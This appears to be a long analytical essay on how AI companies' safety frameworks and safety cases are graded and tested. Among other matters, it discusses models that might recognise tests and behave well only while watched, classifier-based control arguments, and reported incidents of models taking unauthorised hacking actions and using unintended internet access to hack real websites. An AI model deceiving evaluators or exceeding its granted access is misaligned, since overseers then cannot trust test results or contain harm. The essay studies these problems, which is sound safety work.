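The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

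Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew best. The indicators within an area had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

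Averaging the areas hides large differences between them. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade in that area according to the index's grade table, though the written summary gives the highest grade as C-. If existential safety counted for half of the total instead of a sixth, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about half a point, from a C+ to roughly a C.

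The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Four experts who all give a company a C produce the same average as two who give it a B and two who give it a D. In the second case, the grade would depend heavily on which experts the institute had invited.

Small gaps in the ranking don't show that one company manages risk better than another. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. If four experts graded each area, one of them could reverse that order by raising Alibaba from a D to a D+ in a single area. One expert's opinion is much less likely to explain the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

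The institute acknowledges that it has to assume company statements are true, and that it often can't distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. It leaves out some important precautions, such as spending to protect models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. It treats good benchmark results as only a minimum, since many real harms don't appear in them.

A company's grade also partly reflects its relationship with the institute. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A careful company might decline to do either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on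 AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns.

Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies for letting anyone download their models, even though customers can then add the safety controls they need. The objection may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta has published one and has also released many downloadable models.

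### Why the two schemes disagree

Five companies appear in both schemes:

| Company | SaferAI score for framework | Index grade for framework | Index score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is less reassuring because the index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, so the experts were partly judging the same material by the same categories. They also graded newer versions of several frameworks.

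Meta and Google DeepMind swap places in the rankings because the schemes measure different things. Meta does slightly better in a study of written commitments because its framework describes specific scenarios in which a model could lead to catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also counts published research, testing and conduct, where Google DeepMind is stronger. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

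Percentages from different schemes can't be compared. LCFI, a research center at Cambridge, earlier scored companies against 42 policies recommended by the British government, and its best company reached 82%. SaferAI's 34% doesn't mean that AI companies have become less careful since then, because SaferAI deliberately chose a much more demanding standard to show how far the companies are from what people expect of an airline or a nuclear plant. Its scores are best used to compare companies with one another, or to follow one company over time.

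### Does good procedure predict good results?

Both schemes mostly grade what Donabedian called structure and process. Nobody can yet tell whether a good grade means less harm from AI catastrophes. The question is easier to study in hospitals, which record both their procedures and their patients' deaths.

*Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) measured how often 962 American hospitals took the recommended steps for heart-attack patients, such as giving aspirin and reopening blocked arteries quickly. It compared these results with the share of patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Together, the measures of care explained only 6% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

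That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. Assuming both measures follow bell curves, if you picked two hospitals at random, the one with the better procedures would also have the lower death rate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The recommended steps do save lives, as randomized trials had already shown for aspirin. But if nearly every hospital gives aspirin, it can't explain why some hospitals lose more patients than others. Death rates also depend on skills and decisions that the measures leave out, and on chance. So a procedure can work well even if checking who follows it is a poor way to rank organizations.

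In 2015 the American government began requiring hospitals to report whether they followed a set of steps for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Rhee and colleagues examined the effects using records of 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. The share of patients who received a blood test for lactate, one of the steps, rose from 55% in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017. The share who died in the hospital or left for hospice care was 20.3% before the requirement and 20.4% after it.

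New York State had more success with a stricter rule. From 2013 it required hospitals to adopt protocols for treating sepsis, train their staff, and report their compliance and results. In 2019 Kahn and colleagues compared about a million admissions in New York and four other states. New York's death rate fell further than the other states' did, and by the end of the study it was 3.2 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. Requiring good procedure can therefore save lives, but the amount of paperwork completed doesn't reliably show whether it has.

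The evidence for AI frameworks is weaker than the evidence for either sepsis rule, because no trial has shown that a risk committee or a published danger threshold reduces harm. But AI companies' procedures vary far more than hospitals' use of aspirin does, so the differences could matter more.

Researchers could compare the companies' grades with their records of smaller incidents, but there are too few companies to detect a weak correlation. If the true correlation were as weak as the one in Bradley's hospital study, they would need about 130 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison would also be unfair to the leading companies. Anthropic comes first in both schemes, yet its Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorized actions in AISI's hacking tests. Models that are more capable, and that outsiders test more often, will produce more known incidents even if their developers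 are more careful.

### Criteria from other industries

SaferAI uses standards from aviation and nuclear power, industries that have managed serious dangers for decades. Those industries improved largely by studying accidents and correcting their procedures, and engineers could count failures to see whether a correction worked. AI companies would be adopting the procedures without the accident record that shaped them.

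SaferAI would ideally like a company to state its risk tolerance as a limit, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. A nuclear operator can compare such a limit with a risk calculated from a detailed model of the plant, but an AI company would have to use an estimate based mostly on expert judgment. The company could raise its score by publishing a limit even if it had no reliable way to tell whether its risk exceeded that limit. A stated limit still has some value, because outsiders would notice if the company later raised it.

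Stelling and colleagues found that a company could score 75% for governance by copying the best provisions of its peers, but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that good methods of governance already exist and companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. A low score for risk analysis may therefore reflect how little anyone knows about measuring these dangers.

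Even when a governance practice has proved useful elsewhere, its value can depend on details that a checklist misses. In a 2012 study of the financial crisis, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. Anthropic scored 75% for having a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and was the only company to score above 25%. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from its framework whether this person makes the decisions or independently challenges them. The bank study suggests that this matters more than whether the post exists.

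### Paperwork detached from practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why an organization's official procedures can differ from how its staff work. Organizations adopt procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and having them brings trust and support. But following them strictly can interfere with the work. The organization therefore keeps the procedures for show, lets its staff work as they see fit, and discourages close inspection that would reveal the difference, even if nobody intends to deceive.

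An inspection may not show how well a company manages risk. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often can't examine an organization's work directly, so they examine its system for controlling that work. The organization responds by producing more records for them, which can take time away from the work. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

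xAI shows how far words and practice can diverge. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for the tone set by its leaders, largely because its framework states that the company "seriously considers safety and security" and describes several dangers of advanced AI. The experts behind the index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI had also promised to publish its test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

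Whistleblowing policies have the same weakness. The index's experts thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it. OpenAI earned credit for extensive outside testing, though it told the institute that the tests finished only after the model had been widely used within the company. Checking only whether outsiders tested the model would miss this delay and any risk the model posed before the tests finished.

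Graders can look for such gaps by checking each promise against evidence of what the company did. If a company promises to test its models every six months, the grader can ask for the last two reports and their dates. If it promises to protect whistleblowers, the grader can look at what happened to people who complained. The index does some of this, which is its main advantage over a study of documents, but its evidence depends on what journalists and former employees happen to reveal.

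### Commitments rewritten when they start to bind

A company can avoid breaking a promise in its framework by changing the framework first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates as one of the features these policies share. Updates are sensible because models change quickly, but they also let a company remove a commitment just before it becomes hard to keep.

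xAI's draft framework set specific danger thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a grader who read only the final version wouldn't know they had existed.

The most important changes concern promises to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy had an exception, but many readers understood the commitment to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI, the exception grew after the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions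 only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global disaster. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It promised to maintain its existing safeguards, but turned many of the stricter ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its uncertainty over whether models had crossed the danger thresholds made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that the strongest level of protection against theft by foreign governments was not yet possible. Anthropic also argued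 that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Other companies had already loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In September 2025 Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose. It also made one of its thresholds vaguer, replacing the example of AI research moving at twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 with a reference to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The index's experts concluded that Meta had weakened its pause commitment too.

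The argument about competitors is valid for each company separately but dangerous when they all use it. Suppose the first model released without safeguards creates a 10% risk of catastrophe and each further one adds one percentage point. Every company after the first can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. Each also has an incentive to believe that another company has gone first. If none of them had released such a model, the 10% risk would not exist.

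GovAI still prefers Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment openly over the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind if it had to pause, or it could have used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In return for dropping the commitment, Anthropic began publishing a list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it silently later.

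Dropping the pause commitment had drawbacks, however. A company that broke such a commitment by releasing a dangerous model would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A report that admits the risk is too high and explains why the company is going ahead anyway will probably get much less attention. An actual pause would also have been a far more convincing warning than any report. GovAI thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, which makes the loss smaller, but it worried that competitors would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without publishing similar reports.

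Graders have not found a consistent way to treat such a change. One of the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from a C+ in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B- in the summer of 2026. The experts may have valued the new risk reports more than the lost commitment, or a new expert on the panel may have affected the average. The individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can find out.

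SaferAI's approach has the opposite problem because it rewards firm language. A company can earn a higher score for a promise it will never keep than for an honest account of what it will do. A grader could avoid both problems by keeping old versions of each company's policy and listing every commitment whose conditions have since been met. For each one, the grader would record whether the company kept it, broke it or changed it beforehand, and what reason the company gave. A promise that has never been tested would earn little credit. The grader would have to check the policies constantly because they change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions up to February 2026. SaferAI scored version 2.2, and the index's experts read version 3.2.

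### When frameworks become law

Governments have begun to make these voluntary documents mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply. Developers can still drop a commitment, but when they make an important change to their framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

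The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. These companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and sending the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. The code is more specific than the California law about what the framework must contain. Signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justify them, and leave a margin for error. They must also name the kinds of attackers their security is meant to stop.

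SB 53 largely holds companies to promises they wrote themselves, which makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one. A regulator can establish that a company missed a test it promised to run every six months, but it is almost impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to run additional tests "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The European approach reduces the incentive to be vague, provided that the AI Office rejects frameworks without measurable thresholds.

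A company can also separate its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines catastrophe differently from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework uses the same figures as SB 53, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Responsible Scaling Policy is about much larger dangers, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could therefore follow its voluntary policy fully and still overlook a disaster that the law covers.

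Regulators can do more than outside graders because they can demand records. They can compare a company's published test results with its internal ones, check that a safeguard was running on the day a model came out, and find out who approved the release. Those records aren't enough to judge whether the company set its thresholds at the right level or whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker, so regulators also need tests of the models and people qualified to interpret the results.

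*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given leading AI developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Under one of them, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use, so outside testing would no longer come late, as OpenAI's did. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the companies will probably have rewritten their risk management frameworks several times.

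## Safety cases and how to test them

A safety case is an argument that one system is acceptably safe in one stated use, whereas a company's safety framework applies to all its future models. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers, the military and health services have since adopted them.

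A safety case consists of a top claim about the whole system, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each smaller claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a template by AISI researchers that puts evidence under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Test results show only that certain attempts failed, so the safety case also needs an argument that those attempts were as good as the ones attackers would make.

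### A worked example

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) first set out how to write a safety case for advanced AI. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then argues that no part of the system will cause those outcomes, alone or in combination with others. An evaluator approves the system only if the chance of catastrophe over a fixed period is below some limit, such as 0.1%.

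Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer concedes that the AI might be able to, but relies on safeguards to stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Finally, developers might defer to other AI systems whose judgment is at least as good as human experts'. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as models became more capable.

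Suppose a company wants to release a model for a year, and claims that the chance of its helping someone carry out a mass-casualty biological attack is below 0.1%. The model knows too much biology for an inability argument, so the company makes a control argument based on a classifier:

| Claim | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier checks every answer | Server logs | An unchecked answer would show up in the logs |
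| Hired testers can't get dangerous help past it | 2,000 hours of failed attempts | The testers had a customer's access and a bonus for succeeding |
| Attackers will do no better than the testers | The testers' success against other companies' filters | People who found weaknesses there would probably find them here |
| No change during the year will undermine these claims | A plan to retest after every update | Retesting would reveal a weakened classifier |

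The safety case depends most on the claim that attackers will do no better than the testers. Unless this is true, the 2,000 hours are evidence only about the testers, not about the public. The claim is also the hardest to support, because testers won't think of every strategy, and users may together spend far more effort looking for one that works. If there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, and a 4% chance of an attack in that case, this doubt alone contributes 0.2% to the risk, which is twice the limit.

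Routine claims in a safety case can also be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. A safety case that assumed they ran on all traffic would have been wrong for eleven months, even if the classifiers worked perfectly.

### What developers have published

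AISI began a research program on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have published templates for an inability argument about hacking and for a control argument. Companies then started writing safety cases for real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

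Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a more elaborate case about misaligned models, with eight main claims. The claim that supports most of the others is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and carry out harm without visible signs. This is close to an inability argument. Anthropic also argues that it would probably have noticed any serious misalignment that broadly affected a model's behavior, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment it missed.

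In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi went through Anthropic's claims one by one. He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now. But much of the evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at hiding their reasoning or actions, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize those tests. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

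He also rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit harm from broad misalignment that Anthropic had missed. Missing it would mean that Anthropic's understanding of the model was badly wrong, and the same blind spot would probably weaken the safeguards, which is another case of the shared causes problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such misalignment, and safeguards normally prevent 70% of the harm but only 20% when detection has failed. An analyst who used the 70% figure would put the chance of harm at 0.3%, when it is 0.8%.

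Some evidence supports his doubts about detection. He notes that during one evaluation, an AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three of those cases it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached.

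This partly answers the main complaint of Feakins and colleagues, who think AI safety cases concentrate too much on release. Aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe by citing decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to argue the same way, covering every stage from choosing training data to retiring the model.

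It is less clear how much such an argument could prove. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that safety engineers begin by separating the system from its environment, and then usually assess the system's intended use under stated conditions. An AI agent that can write software and recruit other agents has no obvious boundary, and its developers must also consider deliberate misuse. Long argues that applying the engineers' methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. AI developers also often can't explain why a change in training data made a model safer, whereas an engineer can explain why a thicker turbine blade is less likely to break.

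### Predicting results from how a system was built

Aviation regulators faced a similar gap between procedure and results. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for the least critical programs that have any objectives. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that reviewers don't expect to find faults while checking these objectives, and would seriously doubt the development process if they did. How, then, can meeting the objectives be evidence of how often the software will fail?

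Their answer is that it makes reviewers more confident that the software has no faults serious enough to matter. A program without such faults can't fail in the relevant way, however long it runs. Suppose reviewers have confidence p0 that there are none. If there is one after all, suppose it causes a failure with a chance of at most q in each use, independently of other uses. Then:

chance of surviving n uses ≥ p0 + (1 − p0)(1 − q)^n

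If p0 is 0.9 and q is one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is at least 93.7%. For 10,000 uses the lower bound is about 90%. It never falls below 90%, however large n is, because the first term of the formula is constant and only the second shrinks toward zero.

This confidence makes a clean test record far more informative. As Littlewood and Strigini calculated earlier, an observer with no prior knowledge should see only an even chance that a clean run will be followed by another of equal length. For reviewers who start with confidence p0, the chance of surviving r more uses after r clean ones is:

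(p0 + (1 − p0)x²) / (p0 + (1 − p0)x), where x = (1 − q)^r

When p0 is 0.9, this chance is at least about 97.4%, whatever q is. Even when p0 is only 0.5, it is at least 83%. This is because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes very rare failures probably won't cause one during the next run either.

Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how regulators can approve a new aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though aircraft of that type may eventually make 100 million or more. The test flights can't support a prediction about all those later flights, but they can support one about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction about a larger fleet over the next six months.

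AI companies could expand access to a model in the same way, but they would need a much higher p0. A floor of 90% still allows a 10% chance of an eventual catastrophe, which would be unacceptable for an aircraft, let alone for a system that could kill thousands of people.

### Where the confidence comes from

Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate p0. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 programs that met a given group of objectives and estimate how many might ever fail from the kind of flaw those objectives are meant to exclude. They could also count how many such programs have been used without ever failing in that way.

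Certifiers may be overconfident, and a program that has never failed may still contain a fault. By the rule of three, it would also take about 300 programs, all free of faults, to show that fewer than 1% of the programs built to a standard are faulty. AI developers have far fewer than 300 advanced models built by the same method, and they change the method for almost every model.

An estimate of p0 also applies only to a particular system under particular conditions. A model with no dangerous fault as a chatbot may have one when it can run code or send money. Updates also lower p0 unless reviewers check each one. If p0 starts at 90% and each unchecked update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, p0 falls to about 74% after ten updates.

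Deception weakens test evidence more, because a deceptive system's chance of failure depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. If a faulty model would behave perfectly during every test and cause a catastrophe soon after release, a clean test record would provide no evidence of safety. The chance of getting through an equally long period of use without a catastrophe would then fall from at least 97.4% back to 90%. Even 90% would be too high if reviewers had based it on behavior that a deceptive model could fake. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is therefore very important.

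### Testing a standard when nothing fails

Researchers can't judge a standard by counting failures if the software almost never fails. Rushby and colleagues therefore proposed testing the theory behind the standard. They planned to estimate p0 for each level of DO-178C and to model how fleets grow over time. They could then check whether plausible values of p0, together with the flights already completed, were enough to justify each stage of an aircraft's use. They also planned to ask certifiers whether the completed model described their reasoning.

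If the numbers failed the test, regulators would learn that they needed some other justification for their confidence. If the numbers passed, that would show only that certifiers' beliefs were consistent with each other. Certifiers could agree with the model and still be wrong about how many programs contain faults.

AI researchers could run a more demanding test, because they can plant faults in models. They could write safety cases for some models with planted faults and some without, then ask reviewers how confident they are in each. If the reviewers were well calibrated, about 90% of the models to which they gave a p0 of 0.9 would have no planted fault. Researchers would need about 85 such models to distinguish reviewers who are right 90% of the time from those who are right 80% of the time. They could also give half the reviewers a critique by an independent expert to see whether it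 improved their judgments. The results would apply to natural faults only if reviewers found those about as easy to detect as planted ones.

### Paper exercises and confirmation bias

A safety case can satisfy every formal requirement without making anyone safer. In 2009 the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paper exercise. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned about confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. As Clymer and colleagues summarize her concern, the people making the case may leave out an important danger, and evaluators may not notice.

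Similarly, in an earlier report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

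METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with Anthropic's employee survey. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. The survey also asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could also bias the results, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

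METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. A case meant to justify confidence in advance therefore needed support from what happened after release.

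### Do the remedies help?

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, whose writers look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues would use both. Outside experts would write a risk case, the two sides would debate in person, and evaluators would then decide. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry and others have considered and rejected risk cases. They prefer to make the search for hazards part of the safety case from the start. That would help honest developers, but it would leave the search to people who want to release the model.

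OpenAI's guidelines include a smaller version of the trial. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. But the dissenter works for OpenAI and may find it hard to delay an expensive project.

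METR's reviews are evidence that outsiders can find errors that a company missed. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. These reviews improved the arguments, but they don't show that outside challenge leads to better decisions about releasing models, because METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about automated research both times.

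Authors can also state their own doubts. Anthropic's August report lists ways its case could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The claims in the report supported a "very low" risk rating, but Anthropic settled on "low" because of uncertainty. Although thezvi agrees with that change, he complains that Anthropic elsewhere concedes objections without changing its conclusions. A doubt is more useful if the authors say how much it changes their estimate, as in the worked example, where the doubt about attackers was enough to exceed the limit.

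A safety case should also state the conditions for withdrawing it. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a case after release and to revoke approval as soon as evidence invalidates the case. OpenAI's guidelines call for training to pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time. They also call for a plan to pause every affected run if a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case. Outsiders may have no authority to enforce such conditions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop AI systems among the gaps in regulation.

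In the worked example, the company could promise to suspend the model if anyone got dangerous help past the classifier, or if the logs contained answers that the classifier hadn't checked. The promise would do little unless someone regularly read the logs. Anthropic's filters were off for some contractors for eleven months, and such a promise would have made no difference if nobody had checked whether its conditions were met.

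## What happens when people are rewarded for results or for procedure

Whether anyone at an AI company reads the logs depends partly on what the company rewards. People work differently when they know how others will judge them, so judging them by results or by procedure also influences their decisions.

Psychologists compare accountability for procedure with accountability for results by telling people in advance that they will have to answer either for how they reached a judgment or for how accurate it was. In the laboratory, accountability for procedure has usually worked better. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and give up sooner on failing projects. Accountability for accuracy puts people under pressure without showing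 them how to judge better, which the psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

The advantage of rewarding procedure seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) describes three studies in which accountability for procedure consistently improved judgment when each piece of information added separately to the answer, but this advantage did not carry over to tasks in which the pieces interacted. Many judgments about AI safety are probably of this harder kind. For example, a model's hacking skill and its access to the internet may each pose little danger alone but a great deal together.

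Laboratory experiments may also overstate the benefits of accountability for procedure. Patil and colleagues point out that participants usually had to justify themselves to someone whose standards they didn't know, so the safest response was to think carefully. An employee who knows what is on the boss's checklist can follow it, even if it is a bad one. An AI company could likewise follow the published criteria of a safety index, even if they are bad ones.

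### The ten-month forecasting experiment

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer test. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events in a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise each forecast until its question closed.

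The researchers gave everyone the same 90-minute training and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group was accountable only for accuracy. The second was accountable only for procedure. Half of its score came from habits that had been correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of its members' written reasons for their forecasts. The third, mixed group was accountable for accuracy and procedure equally.

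Another group was not accountable for anything. The researchers did not train its members or assign them at random, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

| Accountable for | Error of the group's average forecast | How often a written reason led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Procedure | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | – |

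The errors are Brier scores, here on a scale from 0 to 2, so someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. People accountable for results had about 16% lower error than people accountable for procedure. This effect is fairly small (d = 0.23), about half the size of the gap between accountability for results and no accountability. Lack of training probably doesn't explain why people with no accountability did so badly, because untrained people accountable for results scored 0.269.

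Individuals accountable for results and those accountable for procedure were about equally accurate on early questions, but the results group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who answer only for results are free to experiment and to drop advice that isn't working.

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. The habits of good forecasters can therefore be a useful sign of skill without being a good thing to reward, just as hospital procedures can save lives without being a good way to rank hospitals.

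Accountability for procedure did help people learn from each other. Forecasters in that group wrote the most persuasive explanations, and 85% of the changes readers made improved their forecasts. The average improvement was the same whichever group wrote the explanation, so the benefit came from persuading more readers, not from better advice. The mixed group kept most of this benefit, and its individual members were about as accurate as those accountable only for results.

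The researchers tried only one version of each system, and they acknowledge that better guidelines might have changed the ranking. A more serious limitation for AI safety is that every question resolved within months. People accountable for results received new scores about three times a month, so they could find out which of their methods worked. An alignment researcher studying systems that don't exist yet might wait ten years for a first score, or never get one. The experiment doesn't show that accountability for results would help that researcher. It is better evidence about work with quick results, such as predicting how many dangerous answers a classifier will miss next month.

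### Imitating a skilled fund manager

Even frequent results can mislead when the risk is hidden. Investors in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds, see their returns every year but often don't know how the manager produced them. In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a manager called Oz who has no skill and raises $100 million.

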